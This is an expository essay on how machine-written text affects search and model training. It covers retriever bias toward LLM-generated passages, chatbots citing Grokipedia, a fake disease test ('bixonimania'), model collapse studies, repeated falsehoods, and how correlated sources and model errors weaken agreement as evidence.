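In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 and ChatGPT to rewrite existing passages, which gave them a human and a machine version of each. The researchers and their colleagues compared 100 pairs without knowing which version was which, and judged both versions equally relevant to the question in 99 of them. In one test, the software had to find evidence on 300 scientific claims in a collection that contained both versions of every passage. A neural retriever called ANCE ranked the Llama 2 version of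 the right passage first for 24.7% of the claims and the human version first for 15.3%. With a re-ranker called monoT5, the gap widened to 39.7% against 19.7%.

BM25 showed the opposite tendency, with 21.0% for the rewritten version and 26.7% for the human one. It seems to rank text higher when the words match the question, which probably explains the difference from the Naver result. A plain rewrite replaces some of the words that a person's question is likely to share with the original, while the Naver pages were deliberately written to keep the useful keywords.

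Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers favour machine-written text because they are built on language models and can process such text more easily. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this idea using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, and on this account retrievers wrongly score predictable wording as more relevant.

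Later experiments supported the original finding but not this explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the result for ANCE and two other retrievers. All three had been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions and relevant passages. One of them, Contriever, also exists in a version without that training. On the scientific claims, the version without it put the human passage first more often than the machine-written one (27.7% against 22.7%). The version trained on MS MARCO put the machine-written passage first more often (31.0% against 24.0%).

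The pattern is less regular than that example suggests. Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers on two collections. After training on MS MARCO, the retrievers favoured machine-written text for the top result in seven of the eight combinations. But in three of the eight, the retriever had favoured it more strongly before training.

They also tested the predictability explanation directly. If it were right, a retriever should usually give the higher relevance score to the version that is more predictable to it. On the scientific claims, this happened for 42% of the pairs with the untrained Contriever and 46% with the trained one, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

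*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on labelled examples of relevance favoured machine-written text on all 14 collections, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The other eight gave mixed results. Making the machine-written passages longer did not remove the preference, so their usual brevity does not explain it.

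Huang and colleagues trace the preference to the labelled examples. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest and to use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will also favour machine-written text. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) raises a related problem. People label only some of the documents, and relevance may not be the only factor that determines which ones.

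This account fits the training experiments well, but predictability and rare words can be only a small part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score was never stronger than −0.033 across about 57.6 million question-passage pairs. Retrievers must also be picking up other features of the labelled passages.

Training can change a ranker's preference for machine-written text. Dai and colleagues reversed it in ANCE by penalising the model whenever it scored a rewritten passage above the original. Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on questions paired with human-written Wikipedia passages, and it put the right human passage first for 41.7% of test questions and the rewritten one for 14.6%. When they trained it on machine-written versions of the same passages, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. A company that trains its ranker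 on recent web pages without separating human-written from machine-written text could therefore strengthen the preference by accident. These experiments did not examine the training data of commercial search engines, so they don't show whether any of those engines has the preference.

### Feeding the answers back into the search

Chatbot answers can end up on the web, where later searches can retrieve them. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this over ten rounds. They took 200 questions from each of four test sets and began with a collection of human-written documents. Five language models wrote a text for each question, which the researchers added to the collection. The models then answered again, using whatever the search now returned, and those answers went into the collection too.

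The first round of new texts mostly improved search results. On one set of trivia questions, BM25's top five results included a text with the right answer for 82.0% of questions, up from 62.5%. The new texts filled 81% to 86% of the top five places in results from BGE, a neural retriever, depending on the test set. In later rounds, search results became more alike and less likely to contain the right answer, with average drops of about 20% on two of the test sets. The models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

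The researchers explained this by separating the questions the models got right from those they got wrong. By the tenth round, nearly all of the top five results contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost none did for questions they answered wrongly. The loss of good documents hardly affected accuracy because it occurred on questions the models were already getting wrong. Few answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the early rounds.

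This matters more than the average accuracy to someone checking an answer. In the first round, a reader who doubted a wrong answer could often have found a document in the top five that contradicted it. By the tenth round, the same search would usually have returned texts that shared the mistake or did not contain the right answer.

Human-written documents also fell below 10% of the top 50 results, but the design made this likely. The researchers added five machine-written texts per question in each of ten rounds. That made about 50 texts written to answer exactly that question, enough to fill the top 50. They added no new human documents and removed no bad ones. Their models also date from 2023 or earlier, so current models would probably start with fewer wrong answers. The Naver experiment, which used newer models and pages blended from web sources, also found that accuracy held steady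 while the originals disappeared.

### Grokipedia in chatbot answers

Chatbots can now retrieve a large machine-written reference source, the encyclopedia Grokipedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). xAI's language model Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025). Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles.

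Of the 100 websites that Grokipedia and Wikipedia each cite most, 57 are the same. But *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia draws less on sources rated reliable and more on unreliable ones than English Wikipedia does. This difference in sourcing doesn't show how often Grokipedia's articles are wrong.

*The Guardian* tested GPT-5.2, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, and found Grokipedia among the sources for its answers. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* both describe these tests, so they count as one piece of evidence. heise online adds that Anthropic's chatbot Claude has also used Grokipedia, and says that using it is not wrong in principle.

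ChatGPT cited Grokipedia mainly on obscure topics, according to DigiBanglaTech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses*. It cited Grokipedia for claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that *The Guardian* had already refuted, but not in answers about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or HIV and AIDS. Competition between pages would produce this pattern. A ranker has many strong candidates among the thousands of pages about HIV, but an encyclopedia with an entry on almost everything may be one of the few matches for a minor detail of someone's career. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a variety of publicly available sources.

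These tests show that the citations occur, but not how common they are. Readers who recognize Grokipedia's name have some warning that a claim may be machine-written, but they lose that warning if someone copies the claim to another site and a chatbot cites that site instead. DigiBanglaTech also mentions reports that many Grokipedia articles were copied directly from Wikipedia. A chatbot that cites both encyclopedias may therefore be citing the same text twice.

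### A disease with no other pages

Bixonimania is a fictitious condition, supposedly linked to computer screens, with symptoms such as sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team. They posted fake papers about it online with obvious clues, including references to "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons".

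Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity all treated the disease as real. ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that it was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

The team had made up the disease's name, so at first there were no genuine medical pages or pages debunking the disease for the papers to outrank. A better ranking algorithm would have returned the same papers. To identify the disease as fake, the chatbot would have had to detect the jokes in the papers or treat the lack of other sources as a reason for doubt.

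The case was a deliberate test, so it provides little evidence of how often accidental errors spread. The accounts do not establish whether each chatbot found the papers in a search or had learned about the disease in training. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes the same case, but its summary is labeled "AI generated", so it adds little confirmation.

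*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the invented disease also reached *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, where three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the fake papers as legitimate sources. The journal retracted their article after the hoax came to light. Until then, a reader who looked up the disease could have found a peer-reviewed article that appeared to confirm it and cited papers that existed online.

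## What happens when models train on machine-written text

A search can bring a false page into one answer, but a false page in the training data can affect a model's answers even when it doesn't search. Developers train new models on web text, some of it written by earlier models. This can lead to model collapse, in which successive models gradually lose rare material and may eventually produce nonsense. A model can also learn a falsehood because many pages repeat it. Keeping human-written text in the training data largely prevents the worst forms of collapse but does little to stop models from learning repeated falsehoods.

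### How rare facts disappear

The simplest case is a chain. A model learns from human-written text and writes a new corpus of the same size. The next model learns only from that corpus, writes another, and so on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, identify three errors that can build up along such a chain:

- **Finite sampling.** Every corpus is a limited sample, so some rare items never get into it.
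- **Limited model form.** A model may be unable to represent the real pattern. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for example, has its peak in the gap between them.
- **Imperfect learning.** The training procedure may miss the best version of the model, even with unlimited data.

Finite sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose one document in 10,000 gives the museum's true founding date, and each document a model writes has exactly that chance of including it. If the model writes 10,000 documents, the chance that all of them lack the date is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A model trained only on those documents could then give the right date only by luck. If three documents in 10,000 had contained the date, the chance of losing it would have been about 5%.

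A date that survives the first round of training faces the same risk in the next. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally calculate how long such items last in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). By their formula, a date that initially appears in one document of a large corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. The chance rises to about 82% for a date in ten documents, and a date in 100 documents is almost certain to survive. The time it takes to lose an item is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

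Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare items "early model collapse". In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. If their idealised chain runs for long enough, only one item remains.

Numbers lose their variety in a similar way. Take a normal distribution, the bell curve described by a mean and a variance, which measures spread. Draw M numbers from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw M numbers from the new curve and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since they lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, each round shrinks the expected variance a little. After n generations:

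expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n

With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the chain still collapses. The variance shrinks in most runs but grows so large in a few that the average stays the same. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical run loses nearly two-thirds of its variance over 100 generations.

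Suresh and colleagues find that the spread disappears over a number of generations roughly equal to the number of samples in each generation. Training corpora contain billions of documents, so sampling error alone would take a very long time to eliminate the overall variety of a model's output. Sampling error could still remove a fact that occurs only once in the first generation.

### What happened to real language models

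Shumailov and colleagues tested the chain on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had the model write another 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on this machine-written text, which was as long as the original.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on the real articles and 34 afterward.

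When later generations used no original data, the researchers report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that perplexity in the 2023 version of the study levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28 is 40%, which fits that range, but adding 20 points to a perplexity of 34 would exceed it. The study's researchers saw only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, but their text gives no figure for it.

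The samples of text from the chain without original data look worse than its average scores would lead a reader to expect. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed one symbol in the theory, a change that doesn't affect these results.

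*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) gives clearer figures for partly machine-written data. In each generation, Wang trained a fresh copy of GPT-2, another small model, on 2,000 passages. Some passages came from the previous generation's model, and the rest were new samples of human-written text. The table shows perplexity on human-written encyclopedia text after seven generations.

| Machine-written share of the training passages | Perplexity |
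|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

Perplexity was about 15% higher when three-quarters of the passages were machine-written than when none were, and almost four times as high when all were. The text in the fully machine-written chain also became less varied, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.68 to 0.38. Wang found a similar pattern with Shakespeare.

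Both experiments used small models and little data. Wang's chains trained on partly machine-written text were still getting slowly worse after seven generations, so the table may not show where they would end up. An average over ordinary passages would also hardly change if a model lost a few thousand obscure dates.

### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Developers don't usually discard all their human-written text after one generation of models. Meta's training data for Llama grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the effects of replacing the old data and adding to it.

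Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, in which a model learns a straight-line relationship from noisy examples. Each generation fits the relationship, then uses it to produce new examples with fresh noise. Suppose A is the expected error of the first model, which learns only from real data. For d input variables, T examples per generation and noise variance σ²:

A = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

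If each new dataset replaces the old one, the error after n generations is A × n. If the new data join the old, the error is:

A × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, and squaring reduces the effect of its noise to 1/i².

Size alone does not fully explain why the growing corpus helps. The researchers also considered a corpus that grows at the same rate but contains only output from the latest model. The error then follows the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

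| Generation | New data replace old | New data join old | Equally large corpus, all from the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 7.49 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. By generation 100, the real data make up only 1% of the accumulated corpus, but they still keep the error from growing without limit. Even so, the later models' error can be up to 64% higher than the first model's.

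Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Error rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. However, the "real" text in this test was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test shows that a chain can stay close to its starting data, but gives little evidence of whether it would preserve the unusual material in human writing.

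For images of faces, error still rose when the researchers kept the old images, although much more slowly than when they replaced them. The generated faces still differed from one another in major ways but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. Rare features can therefore disappear from a model's output even when the original examples remain in its training data.

Other work supports the main result. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves for simplified models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some of the human-written data as a simple way to limit the damage.

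### How 1% of machine-made data can cause "collapse"

Developers normally expect a larger corpus to produce a better model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove that this can stop being true if a fixed share of the data is machine-made, even if that share is only 1%. In their simplest case, more data bring the error down towards a minimum of roughly:

minimum extra error = (machine-made share)² × mismatch

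The mismatch is how far the relationship in the machine-made data differs from the real one. When 50% of the data is machine-made, the minimum extra error is a quarter of the mismatch. At 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. Dohmatob and colleagues call any such minimum strong model collapse, because adding more data in the same proportions will not remove it. But a developer might never notice an error as small as the one at 1%.

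The proof covers regression, not the training of a full language model. It assumes that the machine-made share stays fixed as the corpus grows, that the mismatch never shrinks, and that the model trains on all the data, with no bad examples removed. Giving the machine-made data less weight does not solve the problem unless it removes almost all of the data's influence.

Poor machine-made data generally harm larger models more, but this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly. The paper reports experiments with GPT-2 models and image networks that support the theory.

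Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is compatible with Dohmatob and colleagues' because the two studies used different tests for collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error does not grow without limit over many generations if the old data remain. Dohmatob and colleagues found that more data may not keep reducing the error. A model whose error settles slightly above that of a clean model has collapsed only by the second test.

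Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some define it as a rise in average error, whether slight, catastrophic or without limit. Others define it as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare examples, or the appearance of material that was not in the original data. One includes any change in how performance improves with more data.

These differences have led researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

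Definitions of collapse also shift within papers. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare items, but their theorem about bell curves shows that the fitted curve can move arbitrarily far from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts, not because the tails disappear. They conclude that the best-known predictions that future models will become useless rely on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they still take the loss of rare material seriously. For checking facts, the definitions that matter most are the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data, because both can go unnoticed when only average error is measured.

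### Fresh human text and models that learn from each other

People are still writing new text, so a realistic theory has to include fresh human data as well as the old. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, do this for a very simple language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. They prove that if every generation uses a large corpus of the same size, and a share α of it is new human text, the error settles at about:

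first model's error / (1 − (1 − α)²)

The final model's error is about 1.3 times the first model's when half the training text is fresh and human-written, and about 5.3 times when only a tenth is. If the corpus keeps growing and the human share does not fall towards zero, the error eventually disappears.

This result appears to contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' because the two proofs make different assumptions about the machine-written text. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that it remains wrong by a fixed amount, while Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that it comes from the latest model and improves as that model does. Their model can also represent the true word frequencies exactly. Real language models probably fall in between, since newer ones write better text but may keep some of the same faults. Bakshi and Chakraborty's simulations show similar behaviour in other kinds of models, but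 their proof does not cover modern language models.

The web also contains the output of many models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. A stable source in this network is one that doesn't change, such as a supply of natural data or a model that nobody retrains.

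They prove that a model collapses if it belongs to a group that gets no data from a stable source, or if it learns from such a group, even indirectly. For example, if three models learn only from each other, all three eventually collapse. A fourth model that learns from one of them also collapses, even if most of its other data come from people. But a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model has a stable source of data.

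The proofs cover linear regression and a broader family of statistical estimators, over an unlimited number of training rounds. Wu and colleagues consider a model collapsed if its error becomes arbitrarily large relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. They also ran simulations with artificial data and two sets of images. The result is fairly reassuring for language models, because few developers are likely to train a model repeatedly without any human-written text. It does not guarantee that a specialised group of models trained mainly on each other's output would avoid collapse.

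Wang's paper also includes a mathematical model that treats machine-written data like an infection passing between corpora and models. In the main scenario, each case of contamination leads to 2.62 new ones, so contamination spreads. That figure depends on rates of spread and recovery that Wang chose partly from public estimates and partly from assumptions about training and filtering, and is not a measurement of the web.

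Wang's experiments show that text from several models is a poor substitute for human-written text. When all the training text was machine-written, using five models instead of one reduced the rise in perplexity only from 87.6 to 85.6 points. When half the text came from people, the number of models made no detectable difference.

Repeated learning can produce structure rather than destroy it. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes generations of simple networks that settle on a structured dataset. The researchers say their theory still needs to be extended to nonlinear models, which include today's language models.

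### Filtering the text before training

Developers can also remove text before they train a model. Bakshi and Chakraborty calculate what happens if an AI-text detector screens the corpus:

human share after filtering = H × (1 − f) / (H × (1 − f) + (1 − H) × m)

H is the human share of the text before filtering, f is the detector's false-positive rate, and m is the share of machine text it misses. If half the text is human-written, f is 10%, and m is 20%, filtering raises the human share to 82% and leaves 55% of the corpus.

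Filtering out machine-written text with a detector becomes less useful as that text becomes harder to recognise. A detector that guesses at random discards half the corpus and leaves the proportion of machine-written text unchanged. Machine-written text that is statistically almost identical to human writing should do less damage to a model's average performance, but it can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong founding date.

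A verifier addresses accuracy more directly by testing whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model writes solutions to programming problems and 60% are right. If the verifier accepts 95% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, about 97% of the accepted solutions will be right. The developer can then train on text that is better than the model's usual output. This works best where the verifier can run a program or check a calculation.

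The museum's founding date is much harder to verify. A verifier that searches the web may find the attractions page and accept 1897, but one that requires several pages to agree may reject the only correct document. A filter can therefore improve the average accuracy of a corpus while removing some of the rare facts that are also at risk from model collapse.

The evidence for filtering is also less complete than the evidence for keeping human-written data. Dohmatob and colleagues mention several methods for selecting machine-made data but say that rigorous studies of how well they work are lacking. In 2026, Bakshi and Chakraborty wrote that a thorough evaluation was still missing.

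### Falsehoods that many pages repeat

Model collapse begins with the loss of rare material, even if every statement in the first corpus is true. A model can also learn a repeated falsehood without collapsing. It may write fluently, do well on tests and still give the wrong founding date because that date appears most often in its training text.

Suppose one document in a corpus gives the museum's true date, 1911, and 20 give a false one, 1897. If a developer draws a new corpus of the same size at random from the same proportions, the chance of losing the true date is again about 37%, and the chance of losing the false date is about two in a billion.

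Keeping all the old documents preserves the true date, 1911, but the wrong date still outnumbers it. If new pages repeat the two dates in their existing proportions, the true date's expected share stays at one in 21 as the corpus grows. If chatbots always give the more common date, the true date's share falls to one in 100 after they add 79 pages. Deduplication would remove only exact copies.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, shows how a small error can reach a model. In *The Conversation* in 2025, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. Digitising the papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

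The phrase later appeared in papers from Iran, probably through a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By the time of the article, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

To see whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source, but outsiders cannot inspect the full training data of these commercial models.

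This case is good evidence that models can reproduce an obscure error from published text, but not that machine-written text started the problem. The phrase came from faulty digitisation and probably a mistranslation. It is unusually easy to trace because almost nobody would write it by chance. A wrong date for a museum is harder to trace, because a searcher would already need to know which date is wrong.

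Repeated falsehoods and collapse need different remedies. Adding a million unrelated human-written documents would help preserve the variety of the corpus, but it would still contain 20 pages that give the date as 1897 and one that gives it as 1911. To fix the error, somebody has to correct or remove the false pages, give the reliable record more weight, or train the model on the right answer.

### What the progress of the best models shows

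The best models kept improving through September 2026 on the Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, while machine-written text grew to a substantial share of the web. This suggests that such text has not been enough to ruin new models.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that each new generation would be worse than the last. It is much weaker evidence that training on the web indiscriminately is safe, because leading developers do not do that. Schaeffer and colleagues describe developers using more computing power, improving their data and adding new data to old. Developers can also choose machine-written examples deliberately. In distillation, for instance, a small model learns from a larger model's answers, and a carefully chosen set of those answers is very different from whatever a crawler finds.

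These improvements could hide some damage. Suppose unwanted machine-written text lowers a new model's score by two points, while better methods and more computing power raise it by 15. The published score rises by 13, and nobody outside the company can see the two-point loss. To measure that loss, a developer would have to train two models in the same way, one with the machine-written web pages and one without, and compare the results.

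In *Future of AI Models*, Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) measured how similar English Wikipedia articles were to one another from 2013 to 2025, to estimate when model collapse might become a serious threat. Similarity was already rising before the public began using chatbots, and they suggest that earlier language software may have contributed. They did not train models on the articles, so the trend does not show whether model performance suffered.

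Tests of mathematics and programming may not reveal the loss of rare facts, because a model can become much better at both while losing facts that appear in only one or two documents. Researchers could measure that loss by asking successive models about thousands of obscure facts with reliable offline records, such as the founding dates of small museums. They could also record whether the wrong answers became more alike.

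## Why agreement between sources means less when they share an origin

In *Philosophical Investigations* (§265), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who checks a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. The picture cannot confirm the memory unless the picture can be tested too. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind the comparison, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". A reader who finds a museum's founding date on five websites may be in the same position, because all five could have taken it from one chatbot reply.

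### When another agreeing source adds evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is right exactly as often as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four only passed it on.

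Goldman's argument uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. Reading the vertical bar as "given that", the ratio for a claim reported by source X is:

P(X reports it | it is true) / P(X reports it | it is false)

If source Y then reports the same claim, the reader multiplies the first ratio by another:

P(Y reports it | X reports it and it is true) / P(Y reports it | X reports it and it is false)

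If Y repeats everything X says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's report adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y repeats 40% of X's true claims and 40% of the false ones. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to repeat X's claim when it is true than when it is false.

Y can meet this condition without being fully independent of X. Two eyewitnesses meet it because neither relies on the other. Someone who hears X's reasons and looks hard for flaws before agreeing also meets it. Suppose a reporter takes the museum's date from a website and checks it with a method that rejects 80% of false dates and 5% of true ones. The second ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, so the reporter's article is useful evidence even though the date came from the website.

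Readers seldom know how a page's owner found a date, so they have to assume whether pages that agree are independent. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people can treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two experts in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even if neither influenced the other. His objection applies at least as well to websites, now that owners who have never heard of each other can use the same chatbot.

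Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions are not always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. Followers can provide some evidence if, for example, they carefully choose whom to follow. A local historian who copies one guidebook rather than another has probably judged it to be better, but a site owner who pastes in a chatbot's first reply has made no such judgement.

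### The chance that three agreeing pages are wrong

An example with invented numbers shows the difference that copying makes. Suppose a founding date has a 10% chance of being false before the reader looks it up. An independent source gives the same date 95% of the time if the date is true, but only 2% of the time if it is false, which is about the chance of guessing it from 50 plausible years. A copy always gives the same date, whether it is true or false.

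The reader finds three pages that all give the date. If A is the chance that all three would repeat it if it were false, and B is the chance if it were true, then:

chance that the date is false = 0.1 × A / (0.1 × A + 0.9 × B)

If the date is false, the chance that three independent pages all give it is 0.02³, or 0.000008. If the date is true, that chance is 0.95³, or 0.857. Their agreement therefore lowers the chance that the date is false from 10% to 0.0000008 / 0.7716, or about one in a million. Three known copies are certain to give the date whether or not it is true, so the chance stays at 10%.

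Usually the reader doesn't know whether the pages are copies. Suppose each page has an independent 30% chance of being a copy. The probability that a page repeats a false date would then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.314, and the probability that it repeats a true one would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.965. Cubing these gives A ≈ 0.031 and B ≈ 0.899.

The pages may also share a history, so that either all three are copies, with a probability of 30%, or none are. In that case A is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02³, and B is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95³.

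| The three pages | A | B | Chance that the date is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.000008 | 0.857 | About 1 in a million |
| Each has a separate 30% chance of being a copy | 0.031 | 0.899 | 0.4% |
| One 30% chance decides whether all are copies | 0.300 | 0.900 | 3.6% |
| All copies | 1 | 1 | 10% |

A modest suspicion of copying removes most of the value of the agreement. If the three pages share a single 30% chance of copying, the date is more than 30,000 times as likely to be false as with three independent pages. With one page known to be independent, the chance that the date is false would be 0.2%, which is lower than with three pages that might each be a copy.

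More pages don't help if there is still a 30% chance that they all have a common origin. With ten agreeing pages, the chance that the date is false rises slightly, from 3.6% to 4.4%. This is because ten independent sources would all repeat a true date only about 60% of the time, so agreement among all ten is a sign of copying.

For the same reason, it can be reassuring when one page does not give the same date as the others. If only two of the three pages give the date, they cannot all be copies. The calculation then compares 0.1 × 0.02² × 0.98 for a false date with 0.9 × 0.95² × 0.05 for a true one, which leaves only a 0.1% chance that the date is false. This ignores the possibility that two pages could be copies while the third is not, but a reader still has some reason to be wary when every page gives exactly the same answer.

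### How many independent sources ten sources are worth

Statisticians have a simpler way to discount sources that tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent ones.

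The formula comes from averaging. If ten people estimate a length independently, some guess too high and others too low, and much of the error cancels out. But if they all use the same faulty tape measure, averaging more measurements doesn't remove the tape's error. The effective number of independent sources therefore never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred sources count as fewer than two independent ones.

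### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two websites that used different chatbots may not provide separate evidence, because the chatbots may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models would agree on many right answers anyway.

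On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other set, where 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models from different companies. A newer model may therefore make fewer mistakes than an older one, but those mistakes are more likely to match its competitors'. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

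Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline based on how often other models had agreed on wrong answers to the same questions. Across 38 models and ten sets of tests, pairs of models still shared more errors than this baseline predicted.

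Tieman and Markou also looked for signs of which models would share fewer errors. They ran the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts through a file-compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. Texts with similar patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the most agreement possible, shared error averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The relationship with text patterns was fairly weak, but it suggests that two chatbots can express different ideas and still tend to make the same factual mistakes.

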